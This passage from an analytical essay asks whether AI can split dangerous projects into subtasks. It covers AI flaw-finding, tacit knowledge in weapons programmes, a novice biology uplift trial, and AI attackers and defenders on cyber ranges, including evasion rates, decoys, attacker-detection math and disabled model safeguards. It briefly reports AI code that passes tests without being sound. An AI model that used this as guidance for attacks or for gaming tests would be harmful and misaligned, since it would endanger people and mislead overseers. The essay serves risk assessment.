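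The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, and its own assembler and linker were still unreliable. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

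Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, judged the Claude C Compiler a real milestone, comparable to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team (Lattner 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He found nothing new in its design, and he thought several choices served to pass the tests where a human engineer would have built something more general. He therefore thought the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite.

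### Searching for software flaws

Looking for security flaws, which are mistakes in a program that someone could exploit, splits well because searchers can look in different places without needing to know what the others have found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave each run of the model a different part of a program to examine. In one case, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

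Failed runs matter little because the search can succeed even if most of its runs fail. If each run has only a 0.5% chance of finding a serious flaw, a thousand independent runs have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one.

Existing software can automatically check for some kinds of flaw, such as whether a program has mishandled its memory. When Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 reports from an earlier model, all were correct. Results were also good across a wider range of flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as claimed.

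The slow part is now checking and fixing the flaws. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Attackers don't have to fix anything, so the delay gives them time to exploit the flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from such models in the long run, but warn that attackers could have the advantage at first.

Without an automatic check, judging reports can take more work than searching for vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received just over 400 reports in a year and published 43 as vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. False reports took about as much expert attention as real ones, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that something can't be exploited than to show that it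 can.

Parallel searchers also duplicate one another's work. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. A thousand runs of one model will therefore find fewer distinct flaws than a thousand independent searchers.

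An orchestrator can reduce both problems. Microsoft's scanner, codenamed MDASH, divides the search by type of flaw among more than 100 specialised agents that examine the same code, according to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*. Other agents then weigh the evidence for and against each finding, and the system merges duplicates. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot on six open-source projects in which this kind of filtering reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports.

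More searching does not find every flaw. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave models 226 challenges on real software and hardware, each with a goal that testers could verify and no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. Using a flaw against a defended network is also different from finding one, because the defenders can respond.

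### Long-horizon ability or easy delegation?

The commenter who proposed the decomposed time horizon doubted that these successes show much ability to handle long tasks. The commenter argued that a large team of people who each knew little about the project could also search code for flaws or rewrite a program, with similar results. On this view, AIs do well on the longest of these tasks mainly because the tasks are easy to delegate, and only partly because companies can train models on them. The commenter therefore expected less impressive results on projects that are hard to hand to such a team.

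Greenblatt broadly agreed, but pointed out that he had in mind AI budgets of between 1% and 100% of what a human team would cost, not unlimited computing. The AIs were therefore not succeeding simply by outspending the humans.

Some of Greenblatt's results support the commenter. He also asked the AIs to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised heavily, a task that was just as easy to check. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, far less than the months of work they had completed on software. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or choosing which to pursue. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier optimisation left less to gain, but it suggests that being easy to check is not enough when progress on a task depends on ideas.

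Redwood Research's post also distinguishes tasks that developers can check during training but that an AI can't easily check while working. Greenblatt thought the drop in performance from self-checkable tasks to these was much larger than the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If the AIs succeeded mainly because of training, the first drop should be fairly small, so his impression suggests that being able to check and retry during the work matters more.

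The dispute makes little practical difference for the parts of a dangerous project that split well, because the work gets done either way. It matters for predicting whether AI could do the other parts. If easy delegation explains most of the success on software, a months-long horizon there is weak evidence that an AI could spend months on laboratory work or a political campaign.

### Faults that no test covers

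Even in software, parts that pass every test can still add up to a poor program. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that automatically grades solutions to real problems from open-source projects. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how useful the agents are, though METR does not take this as proof of a basic limit on what the models can do, since human feedback or better prompting might help.

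Splitting makes such faults more likely, because a worker who sees one failing test has little reason to consider anything beyond making it pass, including situations that no test covers. The commenter expected a large human team working this way to make a huge number of mistakes wherever tests were missing, and to write code that was hard to maintain. In the compiler project, agents often reimplemented features the program already had, and Carlini had to assign one agent to merge the duplicates.

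Hidden tests catch some of these faults. MirrorCode hides about a third of its tests on average, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if it passes every test. The best versions of the bioinformatics program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one rare use of a minor command. But hidden tests drawn from the same sources as the visible ones are better at exposing memorised answers than at exposing situations nobody thought to test.

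How much these faults matter depends on how people will use the program. Messy code is expensive for a company that has to maintain it for ten years, but it hardly matters to someone who needs to run it only once. A fault that appears only in situations nobody tested can be worse for the one-time user, because a company can usually repair its program after a failure, while a group whose software fails during an attack may not get a second attempt.

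## Why is laboratory work hard to hand out as written instructions?

Laboratory work is often hard to convey in short written instructions because it depends on tacit knowledge. Scholars of weapons programmes have long cited this as a main reason why published science doesn't enable amateurs to make weapons. Experiments with AI support part of their argument, but they also show that novices often fail in the laboratory because of poor decisions they made while planning the work.

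### What people could not write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the term "tacit knowledge". He gave his best-known summary of it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier book, he described a machine for blowing light bulbs that he had watched in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

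The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser from a published design. None succeeded using the published papers alone. The successful laboratories had all dealt with someone who had built a working laser, and advice from well-informed people who had never built one was not enough. One reason was that the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. For example, the length of a certain wire was critical, but nobody had thought to mention it.

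Collins later distinguished three reasons why knowledge stays tacit. People could write some of it down but don't, because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that the reader lacks it. Some is physical skill, like balancing on a bicycle. Some belongs to a community, and people learn it only by working among its members. An AI that has read widely and can answer questions could supply much of what people merely neglected to write down, but people would still have to practise for themselves.

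Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons in 1995. The American weapons designers they interviewed relied heavily on judgment learned from older colleagues and from tests. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from spies, and some British scientists had worked on the American project, yet both countries took longer than the Americans to test a first bomb. This comparison is rough, because producing the nuclear material took up much of the time. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the laboratories stopped work for long enough, the ability to design such weapons might partly die out. An American experiment in the 1960s provides some evidence against the argument. Three young physicists with no weapons experience used public sources to produce a design that experts judged credible, although nobody built the weapon.

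Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that state programmes rarely achieved what their budgets would suggest. One Soviet plant had written instructions from an established site but still needed years of work and help from experienced staff to make the same product. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel re-examined experiments that officials had cited as proof that dangerous biology was becoming easy. She found that the experiments had depended on skills a few people had built up over years, which the published methods barely mentioned.

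Ouagrham-Gormley also found that secrecy made the programmes worse at passing on knowledge, because managers kept teams apart. A group hiding its purpose would want each worker to see only a small piece of the project, but this makes it harder for workers to share know-how.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of failure outside a state programme. It had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, according to Olvera in *Tacit Knowledge*. The cult sprayed what it believed was a deadly bacterium from a rooftop and harmed no one. Olvera traces the failure to mistakes at several stages and argues that the specialists lacked experience with those steps. But not every mistake came from a lack of manual skill. For example, a well-informed adviser might have noticed that the bacteria were too weak to cause disease.

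The cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that it could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands, if the group had managed to release the chemical as first planned. So even a group that succeeds in the laboratory can fail at a later step.

### Hands, diagnosis and teams

The most familiar obstacle is physical skill. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A written protocol may include an instruction to handle a liquid gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment, and experienced people judge this by feel. Students sometimes try a basic liquid transfer more than 50 times before it works. This is a much bigger problem for a relay of short-term workers, who each have to start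 practising from the beginning, than for one person who stays for months.

Working out why an experiment failed is a different skill, which Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls essential and says nobody can get from a textbook alone. When cells die, the cause may be contamination, a faulty incubator or a mistake several days earlier, and the dead cells may look much the same in each case. In the compiler project, an agent could find a bad file by repeatedly halving the set of files and running a quick test each time. But a laboratory worker may wait days for each result, and often can't test half of a procedure separately.

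Current models are weak at deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each agent saw the records up to a certain point and had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An agent that needs such a hint depends on someone who already knows what to look for. The scores may somewhat understate the agents' ability, because the grading was based on what the laboratory had decided, and another choice might have worked too.

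Other know-how is spread across a team. One colleague knows that an instrument gives false readings on humid days, while another remembers why the group gave up on a method that seems promising in theory. No single member could write complete instructions, so recruiting one expert may not be enough to reproduce everything the expert's old laboratory could do. The Soviet plant needed experienced staff as well as documents, which fits this pattern.

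### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether AI could help people who had none of this training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

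All participants worked alone. The staff taught them laboratory safety and set goals, but didn't explain how to reach them or which materials to use. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

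| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did, as did five in the internet group.

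The AI group's largest advantage was in cell culture. Its success rate was 13.5 points higher than the other group's, which fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% versus 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after liquid handling into 22 steps. At every step except the last step of cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) This is weaker evidence than leading on 21 of 22 independent tests, because a group that leads at one step will tend to lead at the next. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42.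 The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

### Why gains on single steps disappeared

The counts behind these percentages show how a group can be ahead at nearly every step and still not finish more often. About 53 people in the AI group passed cell culture, compared with 42 in the internet group, but most of those who passed got no further. About 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, compared with 9 in the internet group, and about 12 passed cloning, compared with 14 in the internet group.

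Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Completing the core sequence therefore came down to passing both virus production and cloning. If success at one had nothing to do with success at the other, about two people in each group would have passed both:

AI group: 14 × 12 / 77 ≈ 2.2

internet group: 9 × 14 / 76 ≈ 1.7

The actual numbers were four and five, which suggests that the same capable people tended to pass both tasks. With so few finishers, one or two lucky participants could reverse the result. AI helped most clearly on a task that more than half of the internet group could already do, while most people in both groups failed at cloning.

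Small gains at the bottlenecks can also compound. If AI really multiplied the success rate by 1.4 at both cloning and virus production, and the two gains combined independently, the rate for the whole sequence would roughly double, from 6.6% to 13%. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, since Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their estimate of the effect on the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but a smaller one remains plausible.

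Most experts had expected more participants to complete the core sequence. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would do so, and the researchers had designed the trial assuming 18.8% and 40.4%. METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, thinks the result still suggests that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

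The trial may understate what AI can do now. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and much stronger ones have followed. Many participants also had little experience with AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image. But the work was easier than a real project would be, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and didn't require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. The trial also didn't measure how much AI would help a team or someone already trained in biology.

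### The same models at a desk

Models from the same period helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of answering correctly rose 4.16-fold (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The equivalent figure for cell culture, the task on which AI helped most in the laboratory trial, is about 1.8.

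One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures the ability to solve practical laboratory problems. Novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most of the tests, the best model alone outscored novices using AI.

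AI didn't help on a long virus design exercise, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Every participant had received the paper containing the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. Much of AI's value to a novice may therefore come from finding the right source. This result is less certain because the participants' instructions omitted something and the models refused some requests.

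Together, the two studies seem to show that AI can give novices the knowledge but not the manual skill. This was a common interpretation of the trial until other researchers examined what the participants had done.

### Wrong answers before the bench work began

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND jointly ran the analysis. The analysis began with the part of the cloning task that needed no bench work, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them.

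The AI group's success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original count. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to happen at the bench. But many participants had also requested extra pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, including the 12 who did.

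If all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have passed. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have worked more carefully at the bench. But it suggests that better advice alone could have substantially raised the success rate at one of the trial's two bottlenecks.

These counts weaken the claim that tacit knowledge was the barrier, but they don't refute it. Of the 60, 31 had a plan that couldn't work. The other 29 had a workable plan, but 17 of them, more than half, still failed at the bench.

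Cell culture is further evidence against the simple version of the claim that tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing laboratory work. It requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected it to be difficult for that reason, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or AI. A motivated beginner can therefore learn some tacit skills without a mentor, given eight weeks, a good laboratory and unlimited attempts.

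Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice is unlikely to notice these errors and may then blame a failed experiment on poor technique. This may also be why people who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture.

Choosing DNA pieces from a fixed list is easy to split off as a subtask because it is short, it needs only the list and the target, and a computer can check whether the pieces fit together. An orchestrator could give the question to several AI runs and test their answers before anyone touched the materials. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled the participants, and that these models cope better with badly written questions. The researchers therefore think a trial with newer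 models could show a larger benefit.

### Is the barrier falling?

Long before chatbots, information and communications technology was helping to erode some tacit knowledge, as Revill and Jefferson argued. A video can show a movement that is very hard to describe in words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

AI may go further than a video by responding to pictures of the user's own work. A novice can photograph a failed culture and ask what went wrong, as they might ask a mentor. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about the same as teams of leading virologists. But in the trial, people who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture. A photograph shows the result but not what the person did the day before, and a novice may not know which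 picture would be useful.

Real laboratory images are also messier than the ones in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026 because existing tests are built around figures selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday data. It describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and areas where models still fall short.

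There is better evidence that AI can improve a procedure when skilled people carry it out. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. Scientists did the experiments and reported the results to the model. The work shows that a model can contribute ideas that weren't in its instructions, but not that a novice could have carried them out.

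### Robots and hired hands

Robots could remove the need for a skilled person at some steps. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments from instructions that customers send over the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to one. The model designed experiments, received the measurements and designed the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and the best ones made it for about 40% less than the previous record.

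The project suited robots and was easy to split into small tasks. Each mixture was a separate small experiment, a machine could measure the result, and a bad mixture wasted only a little material. Software also checked that the robots could physically carry out each design before the work began. People still handled the materials and improved the procedures, and the project involved only one protein. A process that has to keep living cells healthy through many dependent steps would be harder to automate this way.

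In a smaller test described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The robot completed a routine DNA assembly in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the products. The model's first scripts contained errors, mostly wrong equipment names, but it corrected them after seeing the error messages. Because the robot's software handled the movements, this piece of bench work became a programming task for the model.

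Olvera replies that someone first has to build the skill into the machine. Existing automated laboratories are mostly built for particular projects, and experts have to calibrate them for each new procedure. This objection is strong for unusual work, where nobody has done the calibration, but weaker for common procedures, because one expert's calibration can serve every later customer. Olvera also expects automated laboratories to incorporate more tacit knowledge as they become more numerous and varied.

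Contract services can have a similar effect without robots. A customer who pays a company to make DNA or carry out an experiment benefits from its staff's skill without having to learn it. A step that once needed years of training becomes an order, which is easy to hand out as a subtask. But ordering also exposes the project to outsiders. Suppliers can check DNA orders against databases of dangerous sequences, and experienced staff may recognise a suspicious request. This protection depends on how carefully each company checks its orders and customers. A customer who buys separate services must also combine the results and work out what went wrong if they fail, which are the tasks an inexperienced group is worst at.

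### What a new trial would need to measure

A trial with current models would settle more of this dispute than further desk tests can. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR would like to see a trial like this about every six months, but it considers a shortage of people who can run them a bigger obstacle than money.

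Repeating the trial with novices would still leave out the people who may be closest to causing harm. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts will benefit first and that their uplift matters more for catastrophic risk. Someone who is already skilled at lab work and can recognise bad advice might need AI only for the parts they can't do themselves. METR agrees that studies of expert teams are necessary, but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define in research nobody has done before.

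Even a large uplift in laboratory skill would not raise the danger by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One reason for such a gap is that few people with the necessary skill want to use it to kill. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine each year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

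## What changes when a defender fights back?

A live adversary makes it much harder to divide a project in advance. A security team, a police force or a rival state may look for a dangerous project and try to stop it. Cells in a laboratory may die for unknown reasons, but not because someone noticed the experiment. Almost all the experiments on the problem of adversaries concern attacks on computer networks, which researchers can simulate safely.

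### Why plans go out of date

The instructions for a subtask describe the situation at the time someone wrote them. If a defender makes a relevant change every ten hours on average, at random times, the chance that a brief is still correct after t hours is

e^(−t/10)

A worker who starts a two-hour subtask as soon as the orchestrator writes the brief has an 82% chance of finishing before the brief goes out of date. If the subtask waits 20 hours first, the chance falls to 11%. Short subtasks help only if the orchestrator writes each brief just before the work starts, so it can't divide the whole project at the beginning.

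Workers also share the consequences when the defender notices one of them. If 50 workers each have a 2% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none of them does is about 36%, as with the 50 unchecked steps. But repeating a step can't repair this kind of failure, because the alarm changes the conditions for every worker.

Retries lose much of their value for the same reason. Failed attempts in a search for software flaws waste only computing time. But suppose that each attempt on a defended target has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of setting off an alarm that ends the project. With unlimited attempts, the chance of succeeding before the alarm is

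s / (s + d)

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (s) and a 2% chance of getting the attacker caught (d), the attacker's overall chance of success is at most 20%, however many attempts they make. To raise that limit, the attacker has to make each attempt more likely to succeed or harder to detect.

The right next step may also depend on something the defender hasn't done yet. An orchestrator could write instructions for every possible response in advance, but if the defender has four possible responses to each of ten moves, the instructions would have to cover 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. If the orchestrator waits to see each response, it makes only ten decisions.

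### A game with two gates in each row

In a hypothetical game, a player crosses a board of five rows by passing through either a left gate or a right gate in each row. An opponent closes one of the two gates just before the player reaches them. A player who sees which gate is open before each move always gets through. A player who chose the whole route in advance gets through 1 time in 32 if the opponent closes gates at random, and never if the opponent has seen the route.

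An opponent who reacts doesn't always rule out short subtasks. In this version of the game, five workers who take one row each can do equally well, provided that each looks at the board on arrival. As in the Towers of Hanoi, the current position contains all the information a newcomer needs.

Now suppose the player can't see which gate is closed before choosing, and the opponent always closes the side the player used in the previous row. A player who remembers the earlier rows can spot this habit and switch sides every time. A newcomer who doesn't know the last move has to guess, and four newcomers in a row will all guess correctly 1 time in 16. A note from the previous player solves the problem until the opponent notices the switching and changes its habit. A relay facing such an opponent has to pass on what it learns faster than the opponent changes.

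### Long attacks on undefended networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which researchers test attacks and defences. Some of the most widely reported results for AI on cyber ranges come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Attacks on AISI's ranges require long chains of dependent steps, but no defender responds to them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs, as gentic.news reported. In a later round of tests, Mythos Preview finished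 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 runs of Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it had failed to finish in April.

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If a defender had a 3% chance of stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, a 60% success rate would fall to about 23%.

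AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with much stronger protection and no planted way in. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth), and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

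The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected systems worked, and built their own tools. They did adapt, but the network stayed the same while they studied it. When an experiment failed, they gained information and nobody strengthened the defences in response.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Protective software ran automatically on the machines, but no person or AI watched for attacks or responded to them. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. The network was small, with no real users, and AISI had switched off some protective features that didn't work well in the simulation.

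Other conditions probably held the models back. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. But he said the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

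AISI, quoted by Mathur, says a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" the people watching. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the attack and respond.

Models seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%.

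Agents may also fail to realise that something is opposing them. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could keep access to a system after a break-in. Turning on the system's own security controls lowered success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. The agents often mistook a deliberate block for an ordinary error. A relay could make this worse, because the next worker might receive only a note that a command had failed. These controls follow fixed rules, though, so the benchmark doesn't measure how agents cope with a defender who thinks about their next move.

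### The same attacks with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, which had 60 minutes to capture as many targets as it could on two simulated networks.

| Machines defended | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 targets captured | 20 of 30 |
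| One | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The attacker captured nothing in any of the eight sessions in which every machine had protection, either from its own defender or from one central defender with administrator rights over all of them. The sessions tested both arrangements with two different defending models. A central defender cost less than $7 a session. Defending only one machine achieved little, because the attacker could usually choose another with the same weakness.

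The researchers also used two larger simulations from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs training exercises for governments and armed forces. In a military intelligence scenario, Claude Opus 4.6, as defender, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block and took control of none of the 15 machines.

When a defender fought back on a simulated company network, the attacker still gained control, but it needed 12 hours instead of 4 and took over 6 machines instead of 11. The defender had changed the passwords but left its own monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker used that system's records to undo the change. Nobody could have planned this step beforehand, because it relied on information that the defender's move had created.

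### How much of it was a duel?

Much of the defenders' success came from securing the networks early. On the six-machine network, an unopposed attacker captured its first target after 29 minutes, while one central defender had secured every machine within 3 minutes. After that, the attacker faced a much better protected network, but the defender may not have been responding to its moves. Measuring the effect of early securing separately from the effect of responding to the attacker would have required a third condition, in which a defender secures the network and then leaves.

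One accidental result comes close to that condition. A smaller model defending the military scenario put its protective rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack. The attacker still took no machines, mainly because of existing protections, but the researchers stopped the session after less than five hours. On the same network with no defender, the attacker had taken only 3 machines in its first four hours and needed about 48 hours over several sessions to gain full control. Its failure in the shorter session is therefore weak evidence about the defender's value.

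The defenders also had large advantages. They knew the layout of the network and had administrator rights, and on the two larger simulations they started 30 minutes before the attacker. The attacker was noisy even though it was instructed to be discreet, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made detection look easier than it is. The researchers all work for CYBER RANGES or the security company Alias Robotics, so they have a commercial interest in AI defence. They argue that defenders will keep up as models improve, because both sides can use the same models. Their experiments can't confirm this, since the attacker was a February 2026 model well behind the Astra models.

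In the study, dividing the attack among several agents brought no proven benefit even on an undefended practice network with 27 targets. A single agent captured 14 targets in about eight hours, and so did a lead agent with helpers that worked separately. A team whose members could communicate captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14.

Handovers also caused problems in sessions longer than eight hours, when the scaffold summarised earlier work and lost some of what the agent had discovered. The agent then repeated things it had already done. Repetition wastes time on any network, and on a defended one it also gives the defender another chance to notice the agent.

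### Decoys, false alarms and the cost of defending

A defender can also mislead the attacker. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that identifies an attacker and then sends all of its requests to a decoy, an isolated copy of the application. In tests with the decoys in place, ARTEX, an open-source framework that runs attacks with several AI agents, compromised no real target. Every success that the grader confirmed was on the copy.

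Decoys undermine the checks that divided work relies on. A defender who can fake success could make a normally reliable check nearly useless, and the orchestrator would base later steps on a false result. Voting across many runs wouldn't help if they all saw the same decoy. Recognising a trap may not be enough either, since *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites earlier research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

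Automated defenders are not yet reliable. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) gave AI defenders 18 chances to stop a simulated attack on a small company network, and the defenders contained it 13 times. In four of the other trials, the software rejected the defender's report because it was in the wrong format, and in one the defender decided not to act. The attack followed a script, so the trials did not test what would happen if the attacker responded to the defender.

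Defenders also have to keep the network usable, which a count of captured targets doesn't measure. On the 30-machine network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, full coverage worked by making every server unreachable, which few businesses could do to servers their customers need.

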